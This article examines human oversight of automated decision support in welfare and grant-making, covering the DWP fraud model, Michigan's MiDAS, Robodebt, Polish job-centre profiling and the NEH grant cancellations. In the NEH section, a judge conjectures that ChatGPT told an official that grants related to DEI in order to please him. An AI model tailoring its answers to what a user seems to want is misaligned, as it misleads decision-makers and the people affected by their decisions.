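# Human oversight of AI decision support in medicine, finance and public administration: documented cases

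## Decision support and who really decides

A decision support system is software that gives a score, flag or recommendation to a person who is meant to make the decision. Hospitals use such systems to mark scans that may show a bleed in the brain, lenders use them to grade applicants, and welfare agencies use them to choose which claims to check for fraud. Some rely on machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from past cases. Others apply a fixed rule or a points score that a clerk could work out by hand.

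Institutions usually require a person to make the final decision. If that person must act on each case before the system's output takes effect, they are called a "human in the loop". Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the term more broadly, as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm. The three US law professors deliberately include people who merely rubber-stamp the output, because laws so often put people in that position. They also list nine roles for such a person, including correcting errors, respecting the dignity of whoever the decision affects, and giving the public somebody to hold accountable, which a person can do without ever changing a decision.

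### One request, from data to appeal

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot manage until their first payment may ask for a repayable advance. In 2024–25 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid new claimants 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion. DWP used to require a face-to-face appointment for an advance. Trendall recounts in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) that after DWP opened online applications, the National Audit Office (NAO), the state auditor, found the service vulnerable to fraud, with about 100,000 suspect claims in the first eighteen months. In 2021 DWP added a machine learning model to its checks.

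The department describes the model in a public transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in December 2025 with 17 fields withheld. The model receives details of the claim in real time and estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent, based on how past requests turned out. Requests that score above a threshold go to DWP staff for review, according to Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*. The transparency record does not state the threshold. Whoever sets it determines, before any of these claimants applies, how many will wait and how many frauds will go unexamined.

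A DWP employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. The employee sees no risk score and does not know that the model sent the case. DWP also mixes in a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, partly to keep staff from assuming that every case in the queue is suspect and partly to find fraud that the model misses. If the employee approves the request, the check typically delays the money by one day. If the employee declines it, the claimant can ask again or appeal through the ordinary route, and the underlying claim to Universal Credit remains open. The record does not include a reversal rate, which is the share of re-examined or appealed decisions that are overturned.

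A human decides on the requests the model flags. DWP says a human always intervenes and decides, and calls this "the ultimate safeguard". But elsewhere in the record it mentions requests "approved automatically", so nobody reviews a request that no fraud control stops.

In The Guardian's graphic *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023), the last step sends the review outcome back to the algorithm. An employee who wrongly refuses a request may therefore also add a mislabelled example to the training data for the next version of the model.

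### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the official right to make the final decision. Effective authority is the practical ability to make a different decision from the system's, given the available time and information and the consequences of disagreeing. An override is a human decision that differs from the system's output, and the override rate is the share of all outputs that humans override.

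For flagged advances, staff override the model when they pay a request it marked as high risk. How often they do this is hard to establish. DWP told MPs that staff had refused around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, but the override rate can't be calculated without the total number flagged. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what proportion had been upheld. The department replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave neither figure (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

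Ratios in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025) can be used to work out the minimum share of model-flagged requests that staff paid. DWP counts a referral as correct when the employee refuses payment, and on that measure referrals of couples were 0.24 times as likely to be correct as referrals of single claimants. Even if staff refused every flagged single claimant, they refused at most 24% of flagged couples and paid at least 76%. By the same reasoning, they paid at least 42% of flagged claimants aged 55 to 65. Staff who pay that many flagged requests have effective authority over the payment.

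Staff decide whether to pay a claim, but the score determines which claimants are referred to them and have to prove their case. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be referred as UK nationals, although staff then refused UK and non-UK nationals at about the same rate. The NAO noted in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that the over-referred groups were more likely to have to find and provide extra evidence.

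Because DWP hides the score, its staff cannot defer to it. Reviewers who see an automated system's output are susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to follow the system despite evidence that it is wrong, which many experiments have measured. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, also describes the opposite habit, aversion, which is rejecting a system's suggestions on principle. Barot finds that deliberating very briefly makes people more likely to agree with the system, and that disagreeing can seem risky when the algorithm would otherwise be held responsible for the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor similarly writes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may hold back from overriding a system for fear that it will turn out to have been right.

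A manager's effective authority can vary from case to case within one organisation. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a hiring round in which a manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. The manager has the same formal authority over both decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the regulator also found that many employers called their recruitment tools decision support when there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice.

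### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a tool gives a yes or a no, and a person reviews every answer. The tool errs at rate *e*. Reviewers catch a share *d* of its errors, and they wrongly overturn a share *f* of its correct outputs. What remains is the tool's mistakes that the reviewers missed, plus the mistakes they introduced:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases (*e*), and reviewers catch 50% of its errors (*d*) but overturn 5% of its correct outputs (*f*). In 1,000 cases, the tool makes 100 errors. Reviewers catch 50 of them but overturn 45 of the 900 correct outputs. That leaves 95 errors (9.5%), five fewer than without review. If *f* is 6%, reviewers overturn 54 correct outputs and the error rate is 10.4%, which is worse than no review.

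Review reduces errors only while *f* is below *ed*/(1 − *e*), about 5.6% in this example. When the software is more accurate, reviewers must make fewer mistakes of their own for review to help. If the tool errs in 1% of cases and *d* stays at 50%, the limit drops to about 0.5%.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem, like telling aircraft from noise on a radar screen. A more suspicious observer catches more real signals but also raises more false alarms. Telling reviewers to be sceptical will therefore tend to raise both the detection rate (*d*) and the false alarm rate (*f*), while better information about the case can raise *d* alone.

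The override rate comes from the same quantities:

override rate = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts corrective overrides, which replace a wrong output with a right decision. Review lowers the error rate only when these make up more than half of all overrides. The table adds two invented cases to the two above.

| Per 1,000 cases | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs overturned | All overrides | Errors after review |
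|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, *f* = 5% | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 | 95 |
| First example, *f* = 6% | 100 | 50 | 54 | 104 | 104 |
| Good tool, alert reviewers | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Poor tool, passive reviewers | 200 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 194 |

Overrides and remaining errors match in the first two rows only because *d* is one half. The last two rows share an override rate of 1%, yet one process leaves 2 errors and the other 194. A low override rate alone therefore proves neither that the software is good nor that oversight is absent. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to know, independently of the reviewer, which outputs were wrong, and DWP's published measure does not provide this. If a referral counts as correct whenever the employee refuses payment, *d* is 100% and *f* is zero by definition. The department's finding that the model is around three times as effective as random selection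 has the same weakness, because it is based on comparing how often staff found fraud and treating their findings as true.

Researchers disagree about how well people do this work. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, concludes that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot provide the protection that policies assume, and that such policies create a false sense of security. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call the results mixed. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If reviewers overrode a yes/no tool at those rates, and the tool erred 10% of the time, the error rate would rise to 14.6%. Most disagreements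 in the study did not lead to overrides. Experts revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Rating a video is very different from judging a benefit claim, but the gap between noticing an error and acting on it matters for the formula, because *d* should count only the errors that reviewers correct.

The formula also assumes that every case is reviewed. If only flagged cases are reviewed, *d* is zero for all the others. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food benefits, initially assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers fix 80% of the real errors flagged, which removes 64% of detectable errors. When reviewers fixed only 60% of the real errors flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target through AI-prompted review alone, compared with 24 when other cases also received ordinary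 review. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and were not observed in any office.

The formula also counts a wrongly refused advance and a wrongly paid one as one error each, although their consequences differ. A wrong refusal may leave a claimant unable to pay bills, while a wrong payment costs the public money.

### Questions for each case

Sterz and colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight: a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. Turned into things one can look up about a hospital or an agency, and with a check from outside added, they become five questions:

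- Is there a reviewer, and for which cases?
- What does the reviewer see?
- How long does the reviewer have?
- What does disagreement cost the reviewer?
- Who checks afterwards?

For the advances model, an employee reviews flagged requests and the random sample. The employee sees the claim information but not the score. The record does not include the time per case. Contradicting the model has no obvious downside for the employee, because they do not know its output.

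Several bodies carried out checks afterwards. DWP's own assessment concluded that for some age groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect", and the department undertook to retrain it. IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry in August 2026 with no further action. It relied partly on classified information that DWP had shown it, according to its report *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). Such checks can find things that case-by-case review cannot. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of results in bulk. The age disparity is a matter for systemic oversight, because an employee with one request on the screen had no way to see it.

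DWP is testing another model, to select existing Universal Credit claims for review, and again says that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on these questions varies in strength. Public inquiries can often compel documents and testimony, so they are good at showing how staff worked and what managers knew. But governments tend to set them up after a failure, so they are a poor guide to how common failure is. Court records include allegations in complaints and findings in judgments, but a judgment covers only the points the court had to decide, and a settlement may leave the facts unresolved.

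Audits can reveal patterns across thousands of cases, but they often depend on data from the body under audit. The NAO's account of over-referral, for example, relies on DWP's own analysis. Outside criticism also calls for caution. Amnesty International alleged to MPs that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP itself stated that age was the only protected characteristic it could measure.

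Randomized trials assign people or cases by chance to work with or without a tool, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the tool. When they know the right answers, they can also measure *d* and *f*. But the trials are often unrealistic, because volunteers judging invented cases have no backlog and no manager with a target. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a similar trade-off for regulators, since checklists are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical testing across many workplaces takes a lot of resources. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has formal authority, but regulators have to observe what the reviewer does when the output is wrong to find out whether that authority is effective.

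## Fraud, debt and grant decisions issued without individual review

DWP's advances model can delay a payment, but only an employee can refuse it. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system that could issue a fraud finding against a person, add a penalty and begin collecting before anyone at the agency had read the file.

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, compared records and then followed "logic trees", chains of if-then rules that the agency supplied and the software company FAST Enterprises coded. It did not learn from past cases. Five former claimants sued FAST and a consultancy, CSG Government Solutions. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the system in detail in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* and called it "by no means a marvel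 of artificial intelligence". He was ruling on whether the claimants could bring their case, so his opinion does not settle who is liable.

### Michigan: from mismatch to seized wages

A fully automated case ran like this:

1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with the claimant's record and flagged a discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, on paper or through an online account. Online users had 10 days to reply and everyone else had 14.
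3. If no reply arrived in time, it recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Certain answers produced the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.
4. It issued two notices, with the same title and form number but different contents, and a bill. The bill covered the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount, depending on whether the overpayment reached $500.
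5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it sent a demand for the whole sum with interest.
6. If the claimant still did not pay, it intercepted state and federal tax refunds. The agency then garnished wages for whatever the refunds did not cover.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS was not programmed to assess. The system treated a failure to answer the agency's questionnaire as proof of fraud. Many innocent people had reason not to answer, because the agency was asking about benefits they had stopped claiming long before. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, last collected benefits in June 2013. The agency posted the questionnaire to her online account in May 2014 and found a year later that she had committed fraud. It billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted in testimony that she had deleted the agency's emails and left its letters unread because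 she was no longer claiming benefits.

CSG had instead advised the agency to have MiDAS only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. If the examiner disagreed, the case would have waited for a manager's approval, so agreeing with the system would still have been quicker. CSG also wanted the questionnaire to state the sums at stake and make clear that a reply was required, but the agency's new form did neither.

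Some of CSG's advice favoured claimants, but CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the result too punitive. That reluctance may have protected some claimants who had made honest mistakes, and a logic tree has no equivalent.

### What the re-examinations found

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later re-examined the old ones. In 2016, the state worked with the US Department of Labor to review the cases MiDAS had decided alone. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported the outcome. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives figures for cases in which staff had played some part. These figures are interim, because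 in May 2017 the agency had reviewed about half of some 28,000 such cases.

| | Decided by MiDAS alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings re-examined | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Findings reversed | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Reversal rate | 93% | 47.5% |

The gap of about 46 percentage points may not be due entirely to human review, because nobody assigned cases to staff at random and the two groups may have differed from the start. For example, former employers had protested the claims of Cahoo and two of the other plaintiffs, and an employer's protest is better evidence against a claimant than a bare mismatch between two databases. If cases with a protest were more likely to reach an employee, findings in that group would have held up more often whatever the employee did.

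The figures also leave out any errors staff may have caught. Both groups include only people whom the agency had found guilty, so if an employee reviewed a flagged claim and cleared it, that corrective override would not appear in the table. The 47.5% is therefore the share of findings that later failed among those that got past staff. It does not measure the share of the system's errors that staff caught, which is the quantity *d* in the formula for errors after review.

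"Some staff involvement" could also mean very little. MiDAS logged each change in a case's status with an employee's username, or with "batch" if the software had made the change. An employee opened three fraud cases against Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff. The software then moved them from awaiting adjudication to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A witness for the agency nevertheless gave the opinion that an examiner had made the findings. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in handwritten answers that Pak had given more than two years earlier and opened the fraud cases. The software closed them about four hours later.

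Employees followed the same logic trees as the software, even when they did nearly all the work on a case. In Michelle Davison's file, employees' usernames appear beside all but one of the relevant entries. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an address where, by her account, she no longer lived. A notice sent there came back undeliverable in November 2014, and she gave the agency a new address in December, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. In January 2015 the agency issued another finding of fraud, which Davison overturned on appeal in 2017. The logic trees required a finding of fraud when a claimant did not reply, so an employee who followed them had, in effect, no more authority than the software.

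### How averaging creates a false debt

About 4,950 of the reversals in the staff-involved group (72%) occurred because the agency had spread a claimant's wages for a whole quarter evenly over every week.

Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, which is $1,300 a week. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining nine weeks, truthfully reporting no earnings. If the agency has only the quarterly total, it divides $5,200 by 13 and gets $400 a week.

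| | Actual weekly earnings | Averaged weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, working | $1,300 | $400 |
| Weeks 5–13, claiming benefits | $0 | $400 |

Every weekly figure is wrong, although the total is correct. The woman now appears to have hidden $400 in each of nine weeks, or $3,600 altogether. If the agency demanded back $200 of benefit for each of those weeks, she would owe $1,800, and a fourfold penalty would add $7,200.

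Averaging is accurate only when a person earns the same amount every week. People claim unemployment benefits because their earnings have stopped or fallen, so the method is least reliable for the people the agency was checking.

Khadija Cole's notice listed wages of exactly $733.45 for each of the 13 weeks from April 5 to June 28, 2014, the pattern one would expect from averaging. Lawson cited evidence that the agency had flagged her claim through its averaging policy. The agency demanded repayment of $362 a week, $4,706 in total, plus a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a consent judgment during her bankruptcy, as Mendyk did in hers, so neither case is an established false accusation. Cole maintains that she never received a questionnaire or a notice of the finding.

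An employee who checked the woman's file in the example would find the arithmetic correct. The error comes from what the quarterly total leaves out, so even a careful check of the file would not reveal it. For this type of mistake, *d* is close to zero unless the reviewer obtains weekly payroll records, and the agency said it often had difficulty getting these from employers. CSG had recommended averaging as a fallback when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging as a way to establish that someone had worked in a given week.

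When the agency re-examined findings based on averaging, it reversed them unless an employer produced a weekly breakdown, so some of the people it cleared may have misreported their earnings. The reversal rate therefore measures how many findings the agency could not support, not how many claimants were honest. Lack of support is still reason enough to reverse an accusation that carries a fourfold penalty.

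The remaining reversals, about 1,900, make up 13% of the cases re-examined, and ordinary casework might have prevented many of them. In 15% of all reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, nobody had considered information that arrived after the decision. In 5%, about 340 cases, there had been no overpayment and therefore no fraud.

Michigan agreed in a separate lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, to suspend collection and review the old findings. It also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. The law would rule out the fully automated cases, but it might still allow an employee to apply the same logic tree to the same averaged wages.

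The five claimants' suit, known on appeal as *Cahoo v. SAS*, was less successful against individual officials. A federal appeals court had earlier held that the claimants clearly had due process rights if, as they alleged, the agency took their property without adequate notice or a prior hearing. In 2023 the same court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to a summary in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). That standard protects officials from personal liability when earlier law did not plainly forbid what they did, so the ruling is not a finding that MiDAS treated people lawfully.

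### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia ran a scheme with the same flaw on a national scale, popularly known as "Robodebt". It recovered supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*.

The welfare department had compared its records with tax data for years before that. Each year it selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer then checked each file and made inquiries before the department treated a discrepancy as a debt.

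In September 2016 the department introduced an online system that took over most of that work. Officers no longer had to read the file or seek evidence before the department notified a recipient of a discrepancy. Instead, the department expected recipients to enter their past pay or get records from their employers. If they did not, the system could use average annual income, according to BTW Media. By the weeks before Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Officers had previously reviewed about that many people in a year.

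The Australian scheme used the same arithmetic as Michigan's, but over a longer period. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held annual totals. If a man earned A$26,000 from July to December and then spent six months out of work on benefits, his income averaged over 26 fortnights would be A$1,000 a fortnight. He would have correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits, but averaging would make him appear to have concealed A$13,000.

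The department had previously needed evidence before it could claim a debt, but under the online system it could claim one because the recipient had failed to provide evidence. Recipients might have to find payslips several years old from an employer that had since closed. A 2016 law made this even harder by removing a six-year limit on recovering such debts. People who did not respond could face debt collectors and lose their tax refunds. They could ask for a review, but this could help only those who understood that the department's figure might be wrong and could prove it.

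Income averaging predated the online system, as BTW Media points out, so the website was not solely to blame. Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, lists four successive versions of the programme, beginning with the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process". Later versions brought back more staff involvement. As in Michigan, involving an employee did not fix the problem if the employee could rely on the average.

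Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led the public inquiry into the scheme, recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023). Departments would have to explain in plain language how they automate decisions, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms. She also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Publishing the rules would have been especially useful for Robodebt, because anyone who read that the department divided annual income by 26 could have worked out who would receive a false debt.

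Other recommendations concern people who might have stopped the scheme. Holmes recommended giving frontline staff a say in designing new programmes and better ways to report problems. She wanted the agency to pause recovery while someone disputes a debt, unless a law expressly provides otherwise. She also recommended that officials identify important tribunal decisions and report them to senior staff. A successful appeal cancels one person's debt, but the department can keep using the same calculation on everyone else unless someone in charge of the programme acts on the ruling.

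The Australian Government says it has accepted all 56 recommendations, outright or in principle. It acknowledged serious failings in the public service and in institutional checks that should have ended the scheme "long before the Federal Court found it unlawful". The commission's list has 57 items, including an unnumbered one that calls for the repeal of a provision keeping Cabinet documents confidential. Accepting a recommendation in principle commits a government to much less than passing a law does. The commission asked only that the government "consider" the legal framework and the monitoring body.

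### The humanities grants and ChatGPT

MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed rules, but in spring 2025 two US officials used a general-purpose chatbot to help decide which research grants to cancel. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created that year to cut spending. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds work in subjects such as history and literature. Over three days in April, DOGE ended more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million.

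Scholars and their associations sued, and a federal judge ruled in their favour in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026). The judge's account of the process is a court finding based on evidence that included emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, though the government has appealed.

After Trump ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "gender ideology" and environmental justice, NEH staff first rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. Justin Fox, one of the two DOGE officials, then pasted a short description of each grant marked "not applicable" into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters.

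Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. The words "at all" in the prompt meant that almost any connection to DEI would count. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh consulted the grant applications, and neither had any background in the humanities or in awarding grants. Specialists had already assessed the grants, but a yes from ChatGPT could override their judgment that a grant had nothing to do with DEI.

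Some of ChatGPT's answers were absurd. It linked DEI to the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany because the work would celebrate the period's architecture and culture. It did the same for an edition of ancient Roman laws because this "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. Judge McMahon conjectured that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to label grants as DEI, and supplied them to please him. The wording of the question and the lack of a definition might be enough to explain the results.

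Nobody at DOGE seems to have checked ChatGPT's answers. Fox called them an "intermediary step", but the government could not point to one case in which he had read the reasoning behind a yes answer, disagreed and kept the grant. McMahon did not find "a scintilla of evidence" of meaningful review.

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, had legal authority over its grants. DOGE sent him spreadsheets containing ChatGPT's explanations without telling him where they came from. On April 1 he objected in an email to Fox, writing that DOGE should let funding continue where an explanation made clear that a project had no DEI component. He conceded in the same email that "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside NEH.

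The day before McDonald's email, Fox had also warned him about the consequences of resisting, writing that there was "pressure from the top" and that DOGE would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald said afterwards that he had been the final decider. McMahon did not accept this and described his signature as a fig leaf. DOGE had effective authority over the grants, although McDonald had formal authority.

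Under NEH's ordinary procedure, panels of outside experts read applications, staff make recommendations, a council of private citizens reviews them, and the chair decides. Chairs have accepted the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time, but by then several people have read the application. By contrast, McDonald's approval of the cancellations would have rested on a 120-character answer about a short summary.

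ChatGPT's answers gave DOGE a stated reason for many cancellations, and McMahon found that DOGE had ended 1,057 grants because of a DEI label alone. But DOGE's lists of grants to cancel held about 1,477 entries, so roughly 400 had no such label. McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate" after the Biden administration, and DOGE kept only about 40 of that period's grants. Grants that ChatGPT did not label as DEI therefore had little protection, and many of those it did label might have been cancelled anyway for a different stated reason.

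The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the labels. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that officials had written the question and adopted the answers. She held that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that they violated the First Amendment by punishing grantees for viewpoints the government associated with their work. She also held that DOGE had no legal power to end NEH grants. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices but did not require it to pay out the money immediately.

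None of these rulings makes it unlawful to use a chatbot to review grants. McMahon wrote that it did not matter whether a label was correct, since the government could not cancel a grant for its viewpoint. Fox could have corrected wrong labels by reading every application carefully, but the terminations would still have been illegal because the labels were an unlawful basis for cancelling grants.

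The public might never have learned about ChatGPT's part in the decisions without the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision-making, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI. McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. Grantees had received a form letter that cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda but did not mention their own projects. A scholar who did not know that ChatGPT had described their book could hardly have challenged the description.

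The government appealed to the Second Circuit on July 6, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026) reported that on November 16 the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal in another case, about NEH and National Science Foundation grants to University of California researchers. This leaves in place a Ninth Circuit ruling that those cuts probably violated the First Amendment, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). McMahon had drawn on that ruling in her own decision. But declining to hear a case does not endorse the ruling below, and the Second Circuit could still disagree with the Ninth.

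## Risk scores that officials may overrule but seldom do

In Poland, job-centre clerks interviewed each unemployed person whom a program had scored and could change the result, but they rarely did. Spanish police officers have kept about 95% of the risk scores that a program gives to women who report violent partners. Dutch officials checked by hand the benefit applications that a model had selected, but did not know why it had selected them. In Michigan, by contrast, software could decide that someone had committed fraud before anyone had read the file.

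### Poland: 24 questions and three profiles

In 2014 Poland's labour ministry required job centres to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for. Until then, staff had chosen whom to help from broad groups named in law, such as single parents and the long-term unemployed. Critics complained that clerks had too much discretion and favoured people who were easy to place in jobs.

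The replacement was a points score that used no machine learning. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes the scoring. The ministry kept it secret until journalists published a leaked questionnaire and the Panoptykon Foundation, a campaign group, won a court case. The software took eight answers from the person's record, including age, sex, education and disability, and a clerk supplied the other sixteen after an interview. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, with one point added for being a woman. A higher total was supposed to mean that the person was harder to employ.

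The shares in the table come from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

| Profile | Points | Share of the unemployed | Help they could apply for |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 22 | 2–5% | Mainly job placement, with training or start-up money in justified cases |
| II | Over 22, up to 59 | About two-thirds | The widest range, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs |
| III | Over 59 | About 30% | Outsourced services and special programmes, which few offices offered |

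In practice, people in profile III got almost no help finding work. But they kept free health insurance without having to look for a job, so some may have been content with the result.

Several questions measured attitude. Someone who had registered mainly to get health insurance received 4 points, while someone who said they had no chance of finding work and that the job centre should find it for them received 7.

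### Why Polish clerks left the results alone

The ministry reported that clerks had changed 0.58% of profiles. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska compare this figure with their fieldwork in job centres. Other counts were higher, but still below 4%. Nearly half of clerks (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, which means that many knew how to do it.

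Accepting a result took no further work. To change one, a clerk had to type a justification, and the software displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded all changes. The ministry could then inspect these changes. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked time to consider the results in detail, and that they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In many offices the computer's result was effectively final, while in others clerks treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment.

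Clerks had very little time for each person. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each clerk who did this work. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and most interviews in 2015 took no more than four minutes, which left at most 15 seconds per question if the clerk asked all sixteen. Clerks therefore learned little about each person and had little basis for overruling the score.

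Under the ministry's manual, clerks could override the score if they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and their answers. This guidance was aimed at catching people who lied to get help, and it gave clerks less encouragement to help someone whose score was wrong.

### How clerks changed the score without overriding it

Clerks could also influence the result less openly, through how they recorded people's answers. The ministry advised them not to show people the questionnaire or the possible answers. They asked an open question and ticked the option that seemed closest to the reply. The person could not see what the clerk had ticked and could not formally appeal against the profile.

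One question was about what made it difficult to find work, and its list of 22 answers did not include homelessness. For a homeless person, some clerks ticked "too much competition", "health restrictions", or a lack of job-seeking and self-presentation skills. Some made sure that the person ended up in profile III whatever the score. Clerks sometimes skipped questions because they thought they knew the answer.

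How a clerk recorded one answer could decide a person's profile. Suppose a man's other answers add up to 55 points, and he says, "I don't think I'll find anything unless you help me." If the clerk records that he has a chance but needs support, he gets no more points and stays in profile II. If the clerk records that he has no chance and expects the job centre to find him work, he gets 7 more points, for a total of 62, and is put in profile III. In both cases the clerk accepts the software's result, so neither counts as an override.

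In a later article, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) describe such workarounds as invisible discretion, which clerks used alongside their official power to correct a profile. The override rate therefore understates how much authority clerks had, though they did not necessarily use it well. A clerk who guesses an answer may be correcting a crude questionnaire or acting on a prejudice, and the database entry is the same in both cases.

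### Was the Polish score simply good?

Overrides are also rare when a tool is rarely wrong, as the review formula showed. If clerks caught every error and made none themselves, the 0.58% override rate means that the software misplaced only about 1 person in 170.

The ministry adjusted the formula for profiling unemployed people to put about 60% of them in profile II and 20% in each of the others, but it did not test whether the points predicted who would find work. When the government evaluated the scheme, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. The Supreme Audit Office, which examines public spending, found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III.

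Those groups may really have had more trouble finding work, in which case the score was accurate and the ministry was wrong to withhold help. Rambjer (2025) argues in *Prediction versus Discretion* that even a perfect forecast of who will stay unemployed does not identify who would gain most from a job programme, so a caseworker may have good reason to depart from the forecast.

Researchers could still answer part of the question from old records. People who scored 58 and 60 should have been similar, so if those just below the cut-off found work more often, the help in profile II was probably the reason. An unusual cluster of scores on one side of 59 would be a sign that clerks were influencing scores to put people on that side. To measure the errors, someone would have needed to re-interview a random sample at proper length, without seeing the first score.

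Poland abandoned profiling in 2019, a year after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, should have specified which personal data the tool could use. The fault was procedural, and a ministry could have fixed it without giving clerks more time.

### Spain: how VioGén scores a report of violence

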